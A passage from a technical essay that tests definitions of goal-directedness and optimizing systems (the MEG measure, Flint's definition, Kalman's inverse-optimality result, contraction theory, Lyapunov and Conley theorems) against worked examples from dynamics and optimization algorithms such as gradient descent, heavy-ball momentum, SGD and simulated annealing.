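In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best fit is β = log 2, since e^β is then 2, e^(−β) is 1/2, and 2/(2 + 1/2) is 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's actual moves is

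0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always takes the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable but scores zero, because the location of the cheese doesn't affect which way it goes.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make the score negative in such cases. Fitting β also keeps the score from depending on the units of utility. If we fixed β at 1, the average log probability for the mouse that always gets the cheese would be −0.13, and doubling all the utilities would change it to −0.018 even though the mouse behaved the same way.

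They also tested the measure in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown over a cliff. Making the agent's moves more random lowered its score toward zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to several, even an optimal agent scored lower for the stated goal, because more ways of behaving now did well. But when they used a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the agent, the score stayed high, because the agent was heading for the nearest goal squares as if only those counted.

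The measure does not always separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices are connected to an outcome only through certain earlier events, its score for those events is at least as high as its score for the outcome. They conclude that we need not look far into the future for evidence of a goal, since a system directed at an outcome next week must also be directed at the events tomorrow that connect its choices to that outcome.

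### Is there an objective measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that there isn't, and tests MEG with variations on the mouse example. In one variation there is no cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one looking for cheese. The paper concludes that the definition, unless qualified, is too permissive. This is not quite right about MEG, because it gives every mouse in this grid a score of zero. Its weakness is that even a mouse searching hard for cheese scores zero. Scheffler's cat at an empty mousehole is a similar case.

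Another variation replaces the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will fall into whichever way it moves. MEG is zero again, because the mouse's choice has no effect on its utility. On Flint's definition this would be a clear example of convergence, and in discussion he accepts that adding a large black hole to a galaxy makes the galaxy an optimizing system. MEG is positive only if the system could have missed the target by acting differently. That seems closer to what we ordinarily mean by pursuing something, but measuring it requires a list of things the system could have done.

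The paper also gives reasons to doubt that we can say precisely which goal a mouse has. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later, and a definition precise enough to distinguish these goals may be useless outside a toy example. The paper then adds a second mouse, so that each mouse's best move depends on what the other does. This mutual dependence forms a loop, which the kind of causal diagram MEG uses can't contain. If each mouse responds only to the other's previous move, we can remove the loop by drawing every time step separately. But if each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

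These cases show that a MEG score is relative to a choice of actions, outcomes and model. MacDermott and colleagues likewise describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warn that a low score may mean only that we measured the wrong variables. But a measurement can be relative to a choice without being subjective. Once we fix the mouse's options and the utility function, everyone who does the calculation gets 0.19. To show that goal-directedness itself has no objective measure, the critics would also need to show that no choice of variables is better than any other.

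The marble example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose we treat the direction in which the bowl's slope pushes the marble as a choice between left and right, and let utility be higher the closer the marble is to the bottom a moment later. The slope always pushes toward the bottom, so each "choice" scores the maximum of 0.69. We can exclude the marble by refusing to call a push from a slope a choice, but MEG provides no basis for that refusal.

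### Kalman's result

Control theorists had met a version of this problem decades earlier. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which feedback laws are optimal for something. He considered linear systems with a single input u that depends on the state by a fixed linear rule. As possible goals he allowed costs that add up, over all future time, u² and a quadratic function of the state that is never negative. Under mild technical conditions, he proved that a stable law minimizes some cost of this kind if and only if

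|1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 for every frequency ω

where −L(iω) is the complex number by which one trip around the feedback loop multiplies an oscillation of frequency ω. Roughly, the feedback must not amplify disturbances at any frequency.

To see how weak this condition is, imagine an object of unit mass on a flat, frictionless table, pushed by a force u:

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = u

A marble near the bottom of a bowl of oil obeys the same equations with u = −kx − bv, so we can regard gravity and friction as its feedback law. For this law, Kalman's condition reduces to b² ≥ 2k. If it holds, the marble minimizes the total over time of

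k²x² + (b² − 2k)v² + u²

With k = 1 and b = 2, the cost is x² + 2v² + u². No planner that brought the object to rest on the flat table could achieve a lower total cost. With k = 1 and b = 1, the coefficient of v² would be −1, so higher speed would lower the cost, which Kalman did not allow.

Stability requires only that k and b be positive. A stable marble therefore needs at most some extra friction to count as optimizing a kind of cost function that engineers commonly use. If we also allow cost functions that multiply the state by the force, it needs no extra friction. The total of (u + kx + bv)² is zero for the marble and positive for any other behaviour, and we can write such a cost function for every stable linear law. Like the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever happened, it only penalizes the system for departing from what it does anyway.

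Kalman's result is not a problem for Ngo's view, because the marble does not compute the cost it minimizes. It is also not a problem for someone who places goals in the best explanation, because the cost explains the marble's motion no better than the law of motion does. The law contains two numbers, k and b, and so does the cost, but we must work out the law before we can predict anything from the cost. The cost would be the better explanation if it stayed the same when the surroundings changed, so that one goal accounted for many different laws. But when we move the marble to a steeper bowl, k increases and the cost changes with it.

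## Does contraction coincide with reaching a target?

Contracting systems, in which any two trajectories approach each other, are not the same systems as those that reach a target. We can show this with a few equations in one, two or three variables. This mismatch makes it less attractive to define an optimizer as a system that contracts, even though that definition would avoid cost functions.

### Contraction without a fixed target

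Consider a system that follows a signal u(t) from outside:

dx/dt = −x + u(t)

A thermometer behaves roughly like this if x is its reading and u is the temperature of the air. The difference between any two solutions shrinks as e^(−t), whatever the signal. The full solution is

x(t) = x(0)e^(−t) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) u(s) ds

Only the first term depends on the starting state, and after ten units of time its weight is below 1/20,000. The integral is a weighted sum of past values of the signal, in which recent values count most. If u is sin t, x settles into an oscillation with the same period, 0.71 times the amplitude and a lag of an eighth of a cycle. Wu, Kanevskiy and Margaliot (2020), in *k-Contraction*, describe this as a general feature of contracting systems. If the law of motion repeats with a fixed period and trajectories stay in a bounded convex region, they all approach a single solution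 with that period.

Where x goes depends entirely on u. If u is noise, x follows smoothed noise. The contraction rate doesn't show whether the system's goal is to match u. When u changes slowly, x stays close to it, but in the system dx/dt = −x − u(t), which contracts at the same rate, x ends up near −u.

Engineers sometimes want a system's state to depend only on its input, not on its starting state. Davydov and Bullo give the example of reservoir computers, which are machine-learning models for sequential data. Contraction guarantees that these models have this property.

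If the law does not change with time, however, a contracting system must have a single resting point. If a copy of the system starts from the same state one second later, it follows the same path one second behind, so the distance between the two is how far the state moves in a second. Contraction multiplies this distance by at most e^(−λ) every second. With λ = 1, a system that moves one unit in the first second moves at most 0.37 in the next and 0.14 in the one after, and it can never get more than 1.6 units from where it began. Its trajectory therefore approaches a resting point. There can't be two such points, because two copies at rest would stay the same distance apart. The argument does not apply when the system receives a changing signal, because the copy then receives each value of the signal at an earlier stage of its motion.

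Giesl, Hafstein and Mehrabinezhad (2019), in *Computation and verification of contraction metrics for exponentially stable equilibria*, state a version that requires a contraction metric only on a closed, bounded, connected region that no trajectory leaves. The region then contains exactly one resting point, and every trajectory in it approaches that point exponentially. So if the laws don't change over time, contraction on such a region implies a target, and we don't need to know in advance where it is.

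### A target without contraction

The implication does not hold in the other direction. Take

dx/dt = x − x³

which describes a marble moving through thick syrup on a track with hollows at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0. Let V = (x² − 1)²/4. Then dV/dt = −x²(x² − 1)², which is negative everywhere except at the three resting points. Every trajectory that doesn't start exactly on the ridge therefore goes to −1 or 1.

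If we count these two points as the target set, its basin includes every state but one. But trajectories that start at 0.01 and −0.01 move apart, reaching 0.9 and −0.9 after about 5.3 units of time and ending up 2 apart. A different metric would not help, because two resting points never get closer in any metric. *k-Contraction in a Generalized Lurie System* (2023) concludes more generally that contraction theory cannot apply directly to systems with several resting points, which are common in many sciences. Wu and colleagues mention models of epidemics, which typically have one steady state without the disease and another in which it persists.

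A system can have a goal even if it has two possible end points. Foxes with a den at each end of a field can reach safety from anywhere in it, but two that start a step apart may run to different dens.

Limit cycles fail to contract because they preserve differences in timing, and a shove can create such a difference. Suppose that a point circling a centre, with radius r and angle θ, turns faster when it is further out:

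dr/dt = 1 − r

dθ/dt = r

One copy starts on the circle of radius 1, and another starts at the same angle with radius 2. The difference in radius at time t is e^(−t). Because the outer copy turns faster, it gains a total angle equal to the integral of e^(−t) over all future time, which is 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. It settles onto the circle but remains 57 degrees ahead of the first copy. A push that doubled the radius would therefore shift the timing of the rotation permanently without changing its eventual speed.

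Giesl (2018), in *Converse theorem on a contraction metric for a periodic orbit*, applies transverse contraction to such systems, so displacements have to shrink only in directions across the flow. If this holds throughout a closed, bounded, connected region that contains no equilibrium and that no trajectory leaves, then the region contains exactly one periodic orbit, and every trajectory there approaches it.

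### Shrinking volume without contraction

We might ask for less, and require only that regions of state space lose volume. Consider the equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection in a fluid:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian gives the rate at which volume changes. Here it is −10 − 1 − 8/3, or about −13.67, at every state. After one unit of time, any region shrinks to about a millionth of its original volume.

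Neighbouring trajectories nevertheless separate. *Lyapunov analysis of strange pseudohyperbolic attractors* (2018) reports that small displacements grow or shrink at long-run average exponential rates of 0.906, approximately 0, and −14.573. At a rate of 0.906, a displacement grows by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time, so a difference of one millionth reaches 1 after about 15 units. Volume still shrinks because the negative rate outweighs the positive one, and a small ball of starting states becomes a long, extremely thin sheet. The three rates must add up to the rate of volume change, and *Lyapunov exponents in constrained and unconstrained ordinary differential equations* uses this to check its own numerical estimates, which sum to −13.67.

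The Lorenz system does converge in one sense. Let V = 28x² + 10y² + 10(z − 56)². After some cancellation,

dV/dt = −20[28x² + y² + (8/3)(z − 28)² − 2,091]

This is negative whenever the state is far enough from the origin, so every trajectory enters a bounded region and stays there. Because volume keeps shrinking inside that region, the trajectories approach a set with zero volume, and they return to it if pushed away.

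This looks like an optimizing system by Flint's definition if we measure the size of a target set by its volume. But the attractor is roughly 40 units wide in x, so the target is not small if we measure it by width. A tiny error in the starting state also makes it impossible to predict where on the attractor the state will be much later. *Generalized Lyapunov conditions for k-contraction* (2023) finds that the Rössler system, another well-known chaotic system with three variables, shrinks every volume, as Lorenz's equations do.

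### Memory against contraction

Now suppose that a robot moves toward a position g in its memory, and that nothing changes the memory:

dx/dt = −(x − g)

dg/dt = 0

For any fixed g, the robot's position x converges to g at rate 1, because the first equation is the thermometer's with g in place of u. The system contracts if we treat g as an outside signal, but not if g is part of the state. Two robots with goals 2 and 5 come to rest 3 units apart, and the goals stored in their memories also stay 3 units apart.

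This system has a Lyapunov function, V = (x − g)²/2, which falls along every trajectory until x equals g. The target set is therefore the line x = g, where the robot is at the position stored in its memory. The system is also weakly contracting if we measure the distance between two copies by the larger of their differences in x and in g. Davydov and Bullo state that weakly contracting systems with bounded trajectories have either one resting point or infinitely many. This system has infinitely many, one for each value of g.

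The same conflict arises for any system that is retargetable in Flint's sense. Two copies of such a system that differ only by a very small change can end up in different places, whereas two such copies of a contracting system would end up together. Retargetability therefore requires a direction in state space along which differences do not shrink to zero.

A compromise is to let the memory fade slowly, for example with dg/dt = −0.01g. The joint system then contracts. If the robot starts at 0 and someone sets g to 10, the robot is at 9.5 after five seconds, but after five minutes it has drifted back to 0.5. Someone who watched briefly would conclude that the robot can be given a new goal, but someone who watched for longer would conclude that it always goes to 0. Davydov and Bullo remark that reservoir computers seem to work best at the edge of stability. A plausible reason is that the effects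 of earlier inputs last longer when contraction is slow.

Computers mostly use another solution, which resembles the marble on the track with two hollows. Suppose the robot's memory obeys

dg/dt = g − g³

so that the goal is either 1 or −1. If noise changes g from 1 to 0.9, it returns to 1, but a push past 0 gives the robot the opposite goal. Near each goal, differences in both x and g shrink, and only around the ridge at g = 0 do they grow. An experimenter who applied only small perturbations would measure contraction in every direction and would not discover that the robot is retargetable.

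However, a lasting difference between two copies is not evidence of a stored goal. We can include the position of a marble's bowl on a table as a variable in the marble's state. That position stays constant unless someone moves the bowl, so marbles in bowls at different positions never meet. Retargetability requires a persistent difference, but we also need to know how small a change can produce it and what that change affects.

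### Converse theorems

For a system that does settle, we might hope that the existence of a certificate would tell us something more than that it settles. A converse theorem starts from convergence and proves that a certificate exists. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, traces these results back to Lyapunov himself, who proved one for linear systems. José Luis Massera found the construction that most later proofs imitate. For a law that does not change with time, it has the form

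V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(distance from the target at time τ) dτ

where the trajectory starts at x and α is an increasing function that makes the integral finite. This V falls as the system moves, because less and less of the future remains to be added up. For dx/dt = −x, with the squared distance for α, the integral is x²/2.

Vladimir Zubov proved a version that also identifies the basin of attraction. A resting point is asymptotically stable if nearby trajectories stay near it and converge to it. Zubov showed that this holds if and only if some suitable function V is 0 at the point and rises to 1 at the edge of the basin. For dx/dt = −x + x³, the resting point 0 has the basin −1 < x < 1, and V = x² is such a function.

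Giesl, Hafstein and Mehrabinezhad give the corresponding result for contraction. If a resting point attracts nearby trajectories exponentially, there is a matrix M(x) defined on its whole basin of attraction, and M is a contraction metric on every closed and bounded part of that basin. One formula for M follows a small displacement as the motion stretches or shrinks it, and adds up its squared length over all future time.

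For dx/dt = x − x³, on the side where x is positive, this formula gives

M(x) = 1/(4x²)

The distance between two states in this metric is half the difference between their logarithms, so it depends only on their ratio. If two trajectories start at 0.01 and 0.02, the ordinary distance between them grows from 0.01 to about 0.26 after 3.9 units of time, but their ratio falls from 2 to 1.6 and keeps falling. The metric cannot extend across the ridge at 0, because 0 is infinitely far from every positive state.

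A metric of this kind may have little practical use. For x between 0.01 and 1, the largest rate this one guarantees is λ = 0.0002, and the ratio κ of the largest value of M to the smallest is 10,000, so the bound (d/λ)√κ on the effect of a disturbance of size d is 500,000d. If we measure the difference in 1/x² instead, the rate rises to 2, but κ rises to 10¹² and the bound stays the same.

Giesl proves the same kind of converse for limit cycles. If a closed path attracts nearby trajectories exponentially, its whole basin has a metric in which displacements perpendicular to the flow shrink, at a rate as close as we like to the true rate of attraction. Davydov and Bullo cite the converse for resting points as a reason to think contraction is more widespread than people commonly assume. It is also a reason to treat contraction inside a basin as a sign only of exponential convergence.

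### Conley's theorem

Charles Conley proved a theorem that covers systems that never settle. Norton (1995), in *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems*, argues that Conley's theorem deserves that name. The theorem divides the states of any flow on a compact space (for the systems here, a closed and bounded region) into two parts. The motion is recurrent on one part, and a single function decreases along every trajectory on the other.

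The theorem uses a broad notion of recurrence. A state is *chain recurrent* if, for every time T, however long, and every error ε, however small, we can return to it by repeatedly following the law of motion for at least T and then jumping a distance of at most ε. Resting points and all states on limit cycles are chain recurrent. For dx/dt = x − x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, only the three resting points are chain recurrent, and the function V = (x² − 1)²/4 decreases along the motion from every other state.

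Norton gives a stranger example, in which a point moves around a circle in steps, always in the same direction. The steps shrink to zero at the top and bottom of the circle, which are fixed points. Every trajectory converges to one of these fixed points, but every state is chain recurrent, because arbitrarily small jumps past them are enough to bring the point back to where it started. If we remove one fixed point, every trajectory converges to the same target, but no Lyapunov function can prove this, because it would have to decrease all the way around the circle and end at the value it started with. The target is unstable, because a tiny push in one direction sends the point all the way around the circle before it returns.

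By Conley's theorem, every flow on a compact space has a function of this kind, so we learn about a system from which of its states are recurrent, not from the function's existence. A frictionless marble with limited energy has such a function, but every state of the marble recurs, so the function is constant everywhere.

We also can't rank systems as stronger or weaker optimizers by how fast such a function falls. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2021), in *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative*, prove that we can choose that speed on any closed and bounded set of non-recurrent states, provided that it varies smoothly. For example, when dx/dt = −x, log |x| falls by exactly 1 per unit of time wherever x is not zero.

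For a given resting point, a Lyapunov function distinguishes the damped marble from the frictionless one, and a contraction metric distinguishes exponential convergence from slower kinds. But neither can distinguish between systems that obey the same equation. A cup of coffee cools at a rate roughly proportional to the difference between its temperature x and the room temperature g, so it follows dx/dt = −(x − g) in suitable units of time. The robot with a stored goal follows the same equation, so any Lyapunov function or contraction metric that works for the robot also works for the coffee.

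## Do optimization algorithms contract?

Programs that minimize a function are the least disputed examples of optimizers, so they are a good test of whether optimizing means contracting. The simplest ones contract if the function curves upward everywhere. Many others do not, including some of the most widely used.

### Gradient descent

Let f be a cost that depends on several variables x. *Gradient flow* moves x downhill, faster where the slope is steeper:

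dx/dt = −∇f(x)

Here ∇f, the gradient, lists the slopes of f in each variable. The Jacobian of this system is minus the matrix of second derivatives of f, which describes the curvature of f. A function is *strongly convex* if its curvature is at least some fixed λ > 0 in every direction at every point. If f is strongly convex, small displacements shrink at rate λ or faster in ordinary distance. Davydov and Bullo add the converse, that gradient flow contracts in ordinary distance only if f is strongly convex. With f = ½x² + 12.5y², the curvature is 1 along x and 25 along y, so the flow contracts at rate 1.

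A computer has to move in steps of some size h:

new x = x − h∇f(x)

In a direction with curvature c, one step multiplies the difference between two runs by 1 − hc. This factor is between −1 and 1 in every direction if h is less than 2/C, where C is the largest curvature. In the example, this limit is 0.08. At h = 0.1, each step multiplies a difference in y by −1.5, the same factor as for the torpedo that turned back by 2.5 times its error.

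*A Contraction Theory Approach to Optimization Algorithms from Acceleration Flows* (Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo, 2021) shows that the discrete steps of any contracting system also contract if the step size h is smaller than 2λ/ℓ², where ℓ is the most by which a unit difference in state can change the velocity. For the example, this allows only h < 0.0032. The general condition is stricter because a contracting system may also rotate, and a long step along the tangent of a spiral can end further from the centre than it began. Gradient flow on a quadratic cost like this one does not rotate.

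### Convexity in another metric

Wensing and Slotine (2020) prove in *Beyond convexity* that gradient flow converges to a single global minimum if it contracts in some metric. A contracting gradient flow has only one equilibrium, which must be the global minimum because the objective never increases along a trajectory.

One of Wensing and Slotine's examples is f = x² + y² + x²y². This function is not convex, because its value is 19 at (1, 3) and (3, 1) but 24 at their midpoint, (2, 2). Two trajectories that start on the line through these points, close to (2, 2) and on opposite sides of it, move apart at first. But in the metric whose rows are (2 + x², −xy) and (−xy, 2 + y²), distances between trajectories shrink at rate 2 everywhere. Wensing and Slotine show that no change of coordinates turns this metric into ordinary distance, so f is not just a convex function written in different variables.

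We can also build a metric M into the algorithm. *Natural gradient* descent follows the direction that is steepest when we measure distance with M. Wensing and Slotine prove that it contracts in M at rate λ exactly when f has curvature of at least λ along the shortest paths of M. Their example is the Rosenbrock function, 100(x² − y)² + (x − 1)², a standard test problem whose minimum lies in a long curved valley. If we set u = 10(x² − y) and v = x − 1, the function becomes u² + v², and natural gradient descent in the matching metric contracts at rate 2. But choosing that metric requires knowing the shape of the valley in advance.

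Some objective functions have many minima. For example, (x + y − 1)² is zero along a line, and two gradient flow trajectories that reach different points on the line stay apart. This flow is weakly contracting, which means that distances between trajectories never grow. Wensing and Slotine prove that if a gradient flow is weakly contracting in some metric and one of its trajectories stays bounded, every local minimum is a global minimum and all the minima are connected. They point out that the objective functions of large neural networks often have connected sets of minima, but also saddle points, which prevent the whole flow from being weakly contracting.

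In practice, training runs can separate. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small changes to a network early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge toward different minima. This sensitivity fell quickly as training went on. They measured divergence partly by how much the error rises along a path between the two trained networks. If the target is any network with low error, both runs may reach it without converging to each other.

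### Flint's square-root program

The first example in *The ground of optimization* is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², with a step size of 0.001. Each step is

new x = x − 0.004x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

and the program stops when the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸. Flint says that the initial estimate can be "any number whatsoever", and that the program recovers if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running.

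Near the answer he is right. The derivative of the step is 1.008 − 0.012x², which is 0.984 at √2, so each step removes 1.6 percent of the error. Starting from 1, the program finishes in about 1,300 steps. But the cost has two minima, like the track with two hollows, and the program can also overshoot:

| Starting estimate | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Goes to 1.414 |
| −0.01 | Goes to −1.414 |
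| 0 | Stops at once, because the slope is zero |
| 20 | Jumps to −11.8, then goes to −1.414 |
| 21.5 | Jumps to −18.1, then to 5.4, then goes to 1.414 |
| 23 | Jumps to −25.5, 40.5 and −225, and keeps growing |

If the start is more than √502 (about 22.4) from zero, each step lands further from zero than the last. A smaller step size would raise this limit, but no fixed step size works for all starts, because the curvature of the cost function grows without bound.

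The basin of √2 therefore consists of the positive numbers up to about 15.9 and some narrower bands on both sides of zero. If we count both roots as targets, the basin is almost everything between −22.4 and 22.4. Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can represent. In the usual 64-bit format, just under half of these numbers are so close to zero that the program stops immediately, and about half are too large for it to converge. Fewer than 2 percent lead to either root. Flint's description suggests measuring the basin by counting representable numbers, though this may be an odd way to do it.

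Measured by ordinary distance, the program contracts only where the derivative of its step is between −1 and 1, which holds for estimates with absolute value between about 0.82 and 12.9. Estimates of 0.1 and 0.2 move apart at first. Estimates of 15 and 15.5 become 1.62 and 0.73 after one step, which widens the gap between them from 0.5 to 0.89. All four still end at √2. A one-step solver, by contrast, removes all differences between starting estimates immediately.

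### Following a moving optimum

Now suppose the program has to find the square root of a number a that changes as it runs. When a is near 2, its root changes about 0.35 times as fast as a does, so if a rises by 0.001 per step, the root rises by about 0.00035. The program removes 1.6 percent of its error each step, so the error settles near 0.00035/0.016, or 0.022.

The tracking bound from Bullo and colleagues, L/λ² times the speed of the parameter, gives the same figure, since L is 4√2 and λ is 16 here. Davydov, Centorrino and colleagues (2023) prove the bound in *Time-Varying Convex Optimization*, and their proof shows why λ is squared. One factor of λ comes from the lag, and the other from the resting point, which moves by at most L/λ for each unit change in the parameter. The bound requires contraction, so here it holds only while the estimate stays close enough to the root.

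Davydov and colleagues also applied the method to real robots that had to avoid collisions. The best command for each robot changes constantly as the others move. A contracting flow tracked that command closely enough to keep the robots safe, without solving a new optimization problem at every instant.

Flint's definition requires a fixed target set, which a moving optimum does not provide. The tracking bound suggests replacing the fixed set with a small region around the optimum that moves with it and that the system enters from any starting point.

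### Momentum

Gradient descent is slow when curvatures differ widely. With curvatures of 1 and 25, even the best step size leaves 92 percent of the distance after each step. In the 1960s Boris Polyak proposed the *heavy-ball method*, which also repeats part of the previous movement:

new x = x − h∇f(x) + β(x − previous x)

The method simulates a heavy ball rolling downhill with friction, essentially the marble in its bowl, in discrete steps. With Polyak's choice of h and β, each step on this quadratic cost eventually reduces the error to about two thirds of its previous value. The state now includes the current and previous x. *Provable Acceleration of Heavy Ball beyond Quadratics* (2022) notes that any convergent linear iteration of this kind contracts in some constant metric.

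The same choice can fail on other strongly convex functions. *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Lessard, Recht and Packard, 2014) gives an example: a function with its minimum at 0 and a curvature of 25 everywhere except between 1 and 2, where the curvature is 1. Starting from 3.3, the heavy-ball method settles into a cycle of 2.12, 0.65 and −1.80, which also attracts nearby runs. Runs that start close enough to 0 reach the minimum. Because it has two attractors, the method cannot contract in any metric, although gradient descent with a small enough step contracts on the same function.

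Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč (2026), in *Two Answers on Heavy-Ball Dynamics*, prove that Polyak's choice of h and β works on every strongly convex function if and only if the largest curvature is less than 9 + 4√5 (about 17.9) times the smallest. Above that ratio, some runs grow exponentially. Other values of h and β would work on the cost function with the cycle, but Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023), in *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method*, prove that any values that make the method converge on all such functions also remove its speed advantage on quadratic ones.

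Yurii Nesterov's method avoids such cycles by computing the slope at a point slightly ahead of the current one. With a suitable step size, the cost approaches its minimum on every smooth convex function. But *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent* (Attia and Koren, 2021) constructs a convex function on which the distance between two runs that start very close together grows exponentially. On stretches without curvature, the run with more momentum gets ahead. When the curvature returns, the run behind is on a steeper slope, so it picks up more speed and later overtakes the other by a larger margin. Gradient descent with a suitable step size never increases the distance between two runs on a smooth convex function.

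This function is convex but not strongly convex. *Federated Accelerated Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that tiny differences can also grow exponentially on strongly convex functions, but Attia and Koren point out that runs on these functions must soon meet at the single minimum. Contraction is still possible with momentum. Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo construct a contracting flow that becomes Nesterov's method when discretized with a certain step size, though steps that large aren't guaranteed to preserve the contraction.

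### Two players

Suppose that one program controls x and tries to make the product xy small, while another controls y and tries to make it large. If both follow their gradients, then

dx/dt = −y

dy/dt = x

The joint state circles the point (0, 0), where neither player could gain by moving alone, and the distance between any two trajectories stays constant. If the players instead move in steps of size 0.1, that distance grows by half a percent each step and is about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps. The pair is not an optimizing system, even though each player follows a gradient method.

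*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves a similar result for a class of more complicated games. The trajectories are periodic and never reach the equilibrium unless they start there, but the players' strategies, averaged over time, converge to it. If a penalty for large moves adds −x to the first equation above and −y to the second, the pair contracts at rate 1, like the earlier negative-feedback example.

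### Noise and convergence in distribution

Random search draws points at random and keeps the best one so far. If we use it to minimize |x| by drawing uniformly between −1 and 1, the average error after n draws is 1/(n + 1). This goes to zero more slowly than any decaying exponential, so random search does not contract.

In *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual way to train neural networks, the computer estimates the slope from a random sample of the data, which adds noise to every step. A simple case is

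new x = 0.9x + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Two runs with the same noise approach each other by 10 percent per step, like the two marbles on the rolling ship. Two runs with separate noise never settle, and each keeps fluctuating around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. What converges is the *distribution* of x, meaning the proportion of runs that would be in each range of values if we repeated the process many times. It approaches the same limit from any start.

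Wu (2026), in *Geometric Moment Contraction for Stochastic Nesterov Acceleration*, notes that noisy methods with a constant step size generally do not converge to the optimum. The paper gives conditions under which runs with shared noise contract on average, for both ordinary stochastic gradient descent and Nesterov's method. These conditions require the average loss to be strongly convex, but not the loss for each sample.

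*Bridging the Gap* (2017) uses shared noise to prove that the distribution converges to a unique limit if the step size is below 2/C. We can measure the distance between two distributions by pairing each run from one with a run from the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Pairing runs that share the same noise gives an upper bound on this distance, so if those runs converge, the distributions must too.

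The distribution of SGD's iterates can contract even when single steps do not. Suppose half of the data depend only on x and the other half only on y. A step based on one sample leaves the difference between two runs in one variable unchanged, so the differences in both variables shrink only on average. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) proves that the distribution can still converge exponentially when single steps fail to contract.

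*Simulated annealing* adds noise to escape from poor minima. It accepts every proposed move that lowers the objective function, and accepts a move that raises it by d with probability e^(−d/T). The "temperature" T normally falls as the program runs, but suppose it is fixed and there are two minima, with values 0 and 1. Let the chance of moving from the higher minimum to the lower be 0.1 per step, and the chance of moving back be 0.1e^(−1/T). At T = 1, the effect of the starting minimum on the probabilities shrinks by about 14 percent per step, yet two independent runs will be in different minima about 39 percent of the time, however long we wait. At T = 0.2, each run eventually spends more than 99 percent of its time in the lower minimum.

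Lowering T to zero concentrates the distribution on the lowest minimum only if the cooling is slow enough. *Mathematical aspects of the Digital Annealer's simulated annealing algorithm* (2023) proves that how slow the cooling must be depends on the depth D of the deepest local minimum that is not global. If T at step k is c/log k, the chance of climbing out of this minimum at that step is roughly k^(−D/c). These chances add up to infinity only if c is at least D. Otherwise the program may stay trapped forever. With c = D = 1, reaching a temperature of 0.05 takes e²⁰ steps, or about 485 million. *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (2021) finds that convergence also becomes exponentially slower as the number of variables grows.

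We could widen the definition of an optimizer to include convergence in distribution, so that it covers stochastic descent and slowly cooled simulated annealing. But it would then also cover the slowly cooled metal that simulated annealing is named after, because random thermal motion lets the metal's atoms leave higher-energy arrangements and settle into lower-energy ones.

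## Does the verdict depend on variables and boundaries?

Metal settles into an orderly arrangement as it cools only because its heat passes into the air. If we counted the air's molecules as part of the system, the combined state would not converge. So whether a system converges depends partly on how we describe it, and we need to know which choices of description matter.

### Changing the scale

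Suppose we replace the variables x with new variables y, by a smooth change that we can also smoothly reverse. A small displacement becomes δy = Aδx, where A contains the change in each new variable per unit change in each old one. If M is a contraction metric for the old variables, we can define

M′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ M A⁻¹

and then δyᵀM′δy equals δxᵀMδx. The two expressions are the same number, so they fall at the same rate. Whether some metric satisfies the contraction inequality, and at what rate λ, therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates.

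Ordinary distance does depend on the choice of variables. A sound dying away in a concert hall loses roughly the same fraction of its pressure every second. If one sound starts with twice the pressure of another, the difference between their pressures goes to zero. But on the decibel scale, which is logarithmic, the two sounds stay 6 decibels apart as both fall without limit. M′ recovers the convergence by giving each decibel less weight as the sound gets quieter. That weight approaches zero, so M′ is not uniformly positive definite on the decibel scale. This problem can't arise on a closed and bounded region, although the bound on the effect of disturbances still changes with the scale.

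The ratio of basin size to target size depends even more on the choice of variable. Suppose a mill takes stones up to 10 centimetres across and grinds them into grains no more than 1 millimetre across. The target is a hundredth of the basin if we measure by diameter, a reduction of 6.6 bits, but a millionth if we measure by volume, a reduction of 19.9 bits.

Counting states instead of measuring lengths or volumes works for finite sets, though Flint doesn't specify how much smaller than the basin the target must be. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that counting fails when there are infinitely many states. For example, a square-root program that accepts any positive number ends up in a small interval around the root, but we can pair the numbers in that interval one to one with all the positive numbers.

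### Adding variables

One of Flint's readers noticed that we can make any system look like a powerful optimizer by adding variables to it. Suppose the basin has B states and the target has T, so that the system narrows its state by log₂(B/T) bits. Now add n bits that the system resets to zero at every step. Each state in the basin can occur with any of the 2ⁿ settings of these bits, but each state in the target occurs only with zeros:

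log₂(2ⁿB/T) = log₂(B/T) + n

A program that narrows 1,024 possible routes to one scores 10 bits. If it also clears a thousand-bit buffer at every step, it scores 1,010 bits, though it is no better at finding routes.

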